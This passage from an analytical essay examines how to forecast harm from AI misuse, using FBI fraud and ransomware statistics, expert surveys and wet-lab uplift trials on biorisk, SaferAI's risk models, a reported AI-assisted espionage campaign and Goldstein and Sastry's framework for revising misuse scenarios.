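Phishing complaints from this age group rose from 2,856 to 48,064 in two years, which should also make a forecaster suspicious of how they were recorded. AI may have contributed, but so large a rise probably also reflects changes in reporting or classification. The FBI's analysts can assign the type of crime themselves, and the tables by age leave out anyone who doesn't give an age. A change in how analysts classify complaints, or in how many people give their age, could therefore produce a surge without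 any extra crime.

Counts and losses can move in opposite directions. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) reported that complaints fell from about 880,000 in 2023 to nearly 860,000 in 2024, while losses rose by a third. It gives an average loss of $19,372 across all 2024 complaints, but only about 256,000 of them involved an actual loss. The average for those was about $65,000, so an analyst who used the lower figure as the damage per successful attack would underestimate it by a factor of more than three.

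The FBI's total leaves out victims who never file a complaint. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that true losses for 2025 were $148.2 billion, about 7.1 times the FBI's total, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group's figures for cryptocurrency crime and AI-enabled fraud are also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have applied the same multiplier throughout. If so, the correction raises estimated losses but doesn't change their growth rate, and it can't show whether people have become more willing to report.

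That willingness matters because

reported losses = true losses × share reported

If victims reported 14.1% of losses in one year and 17.7% in the next, reported losses would rise by 26% even if actual losses stayed the same. Nobody has shown that the reporting rate rose this much in 2025, and it would be a large change for one year. But IC3 says reporting has surged since its founding, and part of that surge must come from more people knowing that IC3 exists.

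### Which losses come from AI

A forecast of total losses doesn't show how much of them will come from AI misuse. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions AI. A complaint about shares in a fake AI company would presumably qualify, even if the fraudster used no AI. But the FBI also points out that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The $893 million in AI-related losses could therefore be too high or too low, although SecureWorld called it a minimum.

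Victims are also much more likely to notice some uses of AI than others, and they are least likely to notice it in the attacks that most resemble AISI's hacking tests. A victim can see a fake video of a celebrity recommending a stock, but a company that finds its files locked usually can't tell whether AI helped the gang get in. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, whereas only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints the FBI received mentioned AI, with no recorded losses. This may be because ransomware gangs hardly used AI in 2025, or because their victims couldn't tell when they did.

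The figures also arrive late. The FBI published its figures for 2025 losses in 2026, so the first annual figures that include GPT-6 Astra's release won't be available until 2027. By then, developers will probably have replaced the model, so the forecaster will be using evidence about an older generation of AI to predict the effects of a newer one.

### Would a test score improve the forecast?

An obvious way to bring capability evaluations back in is to add a test score to the growth model:

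ln L(t) = a + b × t + c × S(t) + error

S(t) is the best score of any available model in year t, b is the growth that would happen anyway, and c is the effect of one extra point. If c were positive and stable, the score would help predict losses without a stipulated attack path. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, suggest looking for relationships roughly like this, though they doubt researchers will find literal laws of misuse.

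The trouble is that scores and losses have both been rising. Suppose that the score goes up by a steady m points a year from S₀. Substituting S(t) = S₀ + mt gives

ln L(t) = (a + cS₀) + (b + cm) × t + error

The data determine only the sum b + cm, which is 0.31 for the FBI's losses. The table shows three explanations that fit equally well, assuming for illustration that the score rises by 10 points a year.

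| Explanation | b | c | Growth if the score rises 10 points | Growth if the score rises 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has no effect | 0.31 | 0 | 36% | 36% |
| AI explains all the growth | 0 | 0.031 | 36% | 86% |
| Losses would fall without AI progress | −0.19 | 0.05 | 36% | 125% |

While capability grows steadily, the score adds nothing to the forecast, because all three explanations predict the same outcome as the simple trend. Their forecasts differ only when capability jumps. A forecaster would most want the score then, but steady past growth gives no information about how a jump affects misuse.

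Uneven progress would help to separate the explanations, as would comparing crimes that a new model should make easier with crimes that it shouldn't affect. If losses from the first kind rise by 60% after a release and losses from the second by 25%, the release may have raised losses from the first kind by about 28% (1.60 / 1.25). This works only if losses from both kinds would otherwise have grown at the same rate. The analyst also has to decide which crimes the model makes easier, which requires at least a rough idea of how criminals would use it.

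Lukošiūtė and Swanda's observation that phishing didn't surge after ChatGPT's release is an informal version of this approach. It covers one release and one kind of crime, and it doesn't use a test score. Murray and colleagues say very little data currently exists on realised harm that can be linked directly to AI. Even with good data, six annual observations would be too few to estimate both a trend and the effect of a score with any confidence.

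### Asking experts for the outcome

There is no series of human-caused epidemics to extrapolate from, so forecasters have asked experts to estimate the probability directly. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. They asked both groups for the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI passed various tests.

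The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, gives these medians for the experts:

| Condition | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were closed models protected against jailbreaks, and a legal requirement that companies making synthetic DNA and similar material screen their customers and orders. Most of the experts had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers about the effect of AI. The numbers are in the same range as those in GovAI's model of lone attackers, but Righetti worked on both, so the two sets of numbers aren't fully independent.

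These experts used a test result to estimate the probability of harm without being given an attack path. They must have had some path in mind, however, and different experts may have imagined different ones. It's also unclear how much of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% they attributed to the skill tested. If AI beats virologists in early 2026, it is also advancing faster than they expected, and an expert might raise the estimate for that reason.

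Most of the experts thought that AI wouldn't match the top team on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched it.

That result should have raised the baseline forecast. A forecaster who puts the risk at 1.5% if the condition holds and 0.3% overall can give the condition at most a 20% chance (0.3 / 1.5), since the risk if it doesn't hold can't be negative. Once the condition is certain, a consistent forecaster should put the overall risk at 1.5%. Group medians don't have to follow this rule exactly, but a later survey suggests that something was wrong with the conditional estimates. Its respondents put the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, even though o3 had already matched the virologists.

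The two panels had different members, and some of the later respondents may not have known about o3. People may also overreact to a hypothetical condition when a question singles it out. Either way, an official who had planned to act when the estimate reached 1.5% would have had to choose between the earlier panel's conditional answer and the later panel's actual forecast.

### Predictions registered before a trial

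In the later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial before learning the outcome. As a group, the respondents overestimated how well the novices would do, and the specialists made the least accurate predictions.

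| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts came in between. The groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that forecasters outperform specialists in general. It suggests that someone can know how to do laboratory work without knowing how often a beginner will manage it.

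The o3 result and the trial show that experts erred in opposite directions. They expected AI to take longer than it did to pass a written test, and they overestimated how much it would help people doing laboratory work. Raising all their forecasts to correct the first error would have made the second worse.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the result. Their median forecast of a major outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty of them didn't change their answer, 26 lowered it and 9 raised it. Parry and colleagues also asked what they would forecast if a repeat of the trial with newer models gave different results. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded and 1.3% if half did.

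Like SaferAI's, this mapping links a capability test to harm, but it doesn't model the attack steps in between. The respondents estimated that a tenfold rise in the trial's success rate would multiply the risk by a little over four, presumably because they thought a lack of laboratory skill is only one of the things stopping an attacker. The mapping is useful for deciding how seriously to take the next trial, but such outbreaks are too rare for anyone to check the estimated risk against real outcomes soon.

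Experts' long-term forecasts have a poor record in general. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 such forecasts from 16 papers, in which most papers had a success rate below 50%. They still recommend structured forecasting, partly because observed misuse can't show what a future model will make possible.

### Total risk or one step at a time?

Risk modellers disagree about whether to ask experts for the total, as in these surveys, or for each step, as SaferAI does. The best argument for asking about the total is that experts can include effects that the modeller's formula, a product of fixed factors, leaves out. If an attack became very profitable, many more criminals would try it. Companies losing a lot of money would then spend more on defence, the easiest targets would run out, and a government might step in. Any of these effects could change the total severalfold.

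Experts asked to estimate total misuse can also use everything they know about a model. Someone who has worked with Claude Mythos Preview for a week knows far more about it than they could learn from its scores on two benchmarks.

The argument for narrow questions is that a broad question leaves each expert to make unstated assumptions. Two experts who give different totals may disagree about AI, or they may have pictured different attackers. Narrow questions make it easier for experts to consider the same event, and when they do, any remaining differences are real disagreements. Murray and colleagues say that publishing the individual numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

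However, experts can agree on every factor in a model and still disagree about the result, without the model showing it. Suppose ten experts agree on the factors in a ransomware model, and these multiply to $500 million a year. When asked for the total directly, they give figures from $50 million to $5 billion. They must disagree about how the factors combine or about something the model omits. The modeller settled that question by choosing the formula, so the $500 million would reflect the modeller's view more than theirs.

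Asking experts directly for total harm is probably the better way to forecast it, especially if they have to explain their reasoning. Estimating the steps is more useful for choosing defences. It is better still to do both, as Halstead and Righetti did for computer worms, because a large gap between the two answers suggests that the model is missing something. Researchers could test which method is more accurate for cybercrime by having one group of experts estimate next year's losses directly and another estimate the factors, then comparing both results with the FBI's next report.

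### Checking a scenario model against events

Murray and colleagues' check on a risk model is whether a predicted tenfold rise in damage appears. It works only if the rise would be visible in total losses, which depends on the share of those losses that the crime in the scenario causes. The upper limit of the 2026 forecast is about 52% above the central figure. A tenfold rise in one kind of crime adds nine times its original share to the total, so the crime must already cause about 6% of all losses for the rise to push the total past that limit. Data breaches cause about 2%, so a tenfold rise in losses from them would add only about 19% to the total, which would look like an ordinary bad year.

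The analyst should therefore compare the model with losses from the same kind of crime. This works quite well for data breaches but badly for ransomware, because the FBI's loss figure normally excludes lost business, staff time and equipment, and some victims report no amount. The FBI recorded $32 million in ransomware losses for 2025, or about $9,000 per complaint. The gang in SaferAI's small-business scenario hopes for a ransom of $100,000, but this difference is due more to gaps in the records than to errors in the model.

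Checking each factor separately also helps, because a model that overestimates the number of gangs and underestimates the damage per attack could still produce the right total by luck. The FBI identified 63 new ransomware variants in 2025. Comparing such counts over time would give a rough check on growth in the number of gangs, although one gang can use several variants.

If a predicted rise does not appear, how strongly that counts against the model depends on whether the model's conditions held. Suppose that if attackers had full access, the chance of seeing no rise would be 5% if the model were right and 60% if it were wrong. Seeing no rise would then be 12 times as likely under a wrong model, which is strong evidence against the model. But suppose there is a 70% chance that attackers never got full access, and that without it no rise is 60% likely whether or not the model is right. The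 chance of seeing no rise under a correct model then goes up to 43.5%, and the ratio drops to about 1.4, which is very weak evidence. Anyone who publishes a conditional estimate should therefore also publish a way to tell whether its condition has been met.

Uplift trials avoid much of this problem because the researchers control who has access to the AI. They could register a prediction about one of SaferAI's steps, such as moving between machines, and then test volunteers on a simulated network with and without AI. The result would arrive in months and would test that step directly, but not the estimates of how many gangs there are or how often they attack.

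### The espionage campaign of November 2025

SaferAI's models estimated that the risk of state espionage was lower with the AI of late 2025 than without it. In November 2025, a month before SaferAI published this result, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which the attackers had used AI to run much of the operation. The campaign seems to contradict the estimate, but it does not necessarily refute the model.

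The campaign counts against the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Attackers who hand much of an operation to AI presumably expect it to help, and if such groups keep using it for years, that will be good evidence that it helps.

But the model's output is expected harm per year, and one campaign gives almost no information about whether that has gone up or down. Suppose a state runs 20 AI-assisted campaigns a year and a developer has a 10% chance of detecting each. The chance of at least one public report is 88%, whether AI raises the campaigns' success rate from 20% to 30% or lowers it to 15%. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst would need to know how often similar groups succeed with and without AI, and how much they steal.

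The analyst would also need to know what the group would have done without AI. If it would have attacked the same organisations by hand, AI may have saved it effort without adding much harm. SaferAI's scenario covers only one kind of target and one method, so a campaign that differed in either would be only indirect evidence about the estimate for that scenario.

Detection is also uneven, and the most careful groups are the least likely to appear in any developer's report. The simulated experts' narrow ranges are a better reason to distrust SaferAI's lower figure than the campaign is.

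### How incidents should change the scenarios

A single observed campaign is more useful for choosing which scenarios to model than for estimating their total harm. Goldstein and Sastry divide assessing misuse into three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can do something harmful at all, which testers usually investigate by red-teaming. Performance is how well the system does it, including its cost and reliability compared with other tools. Observed use is whether people use the system that way, and the evidence comes from developers' monitoring, journalists' investigations and incident databases.

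Most capability evaluations belong to the first two stages. Goldstein and Sastry warn that analysts often misjudge what an adversary will do, sometimes because they imagine what they would do themselves. In the 1980s, US officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, the threat came from criminals who used encryption to hide from the police.

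They suggest asking three things about each observed misuse: what the system did, who used it and how often. Their example is a test of whether terrorists could use a language model to design a chemical weapon. If terrorists instead use it to plan the timing and location of an ordinary attack, the analyst should change the steps in the scenario. If a state with little knowledge of chemistry is using it for weapons, the scenario has the wrong attacker. Repeated requests from dozens of groups imply far more attempts than a single request from one person. The case of the criminal who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations is a reason to change the attacker in some cyber scenarios.

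The revision shouldn't simply follow the counts, because victims may recognise AI more often in some crimes than in others. In the FBI's data, complaints that mention AI are 272 times as common for investment scams as for ransomware. If victims recognised AI in half of the scams that used it but in only one in 200 of the ransomware attacks that did, the corrected numbers would be about 8,700 scams and 3,200 ransomware attacks, a ratio of less than three. These detection rates are invented, and no one knows the real ones, but an analyst who moved all the effort from ransomware to scams would be assuming that the real rates are equal. Goldstein and Sastry write that collecting more public cases may not fix this kind of bias, because the hidden cases may be systematically different.

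Testers should also return to the earlier stages after incidents. If criminals are using a model for something that no evaluation covers, testers can measure how well the next model does it before release. Anthropic's report, for instance, is a reason to test whether a model can coordinate a whole espionage campaign, not only whether it can write the malware.

This process can correct a poor choice of scenario, but only after someone has suffered the attack and noticed it. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that their framework reduces uncertainty only for misuses that somebody has thought to ask about. They give the example of an AI system that imitates voices and breaks into air traffic control radio to cause crashes. If nobody has thought of this attack, nobody will have tested whether it would fool pilots, and there will be no incident data on it until it happens.
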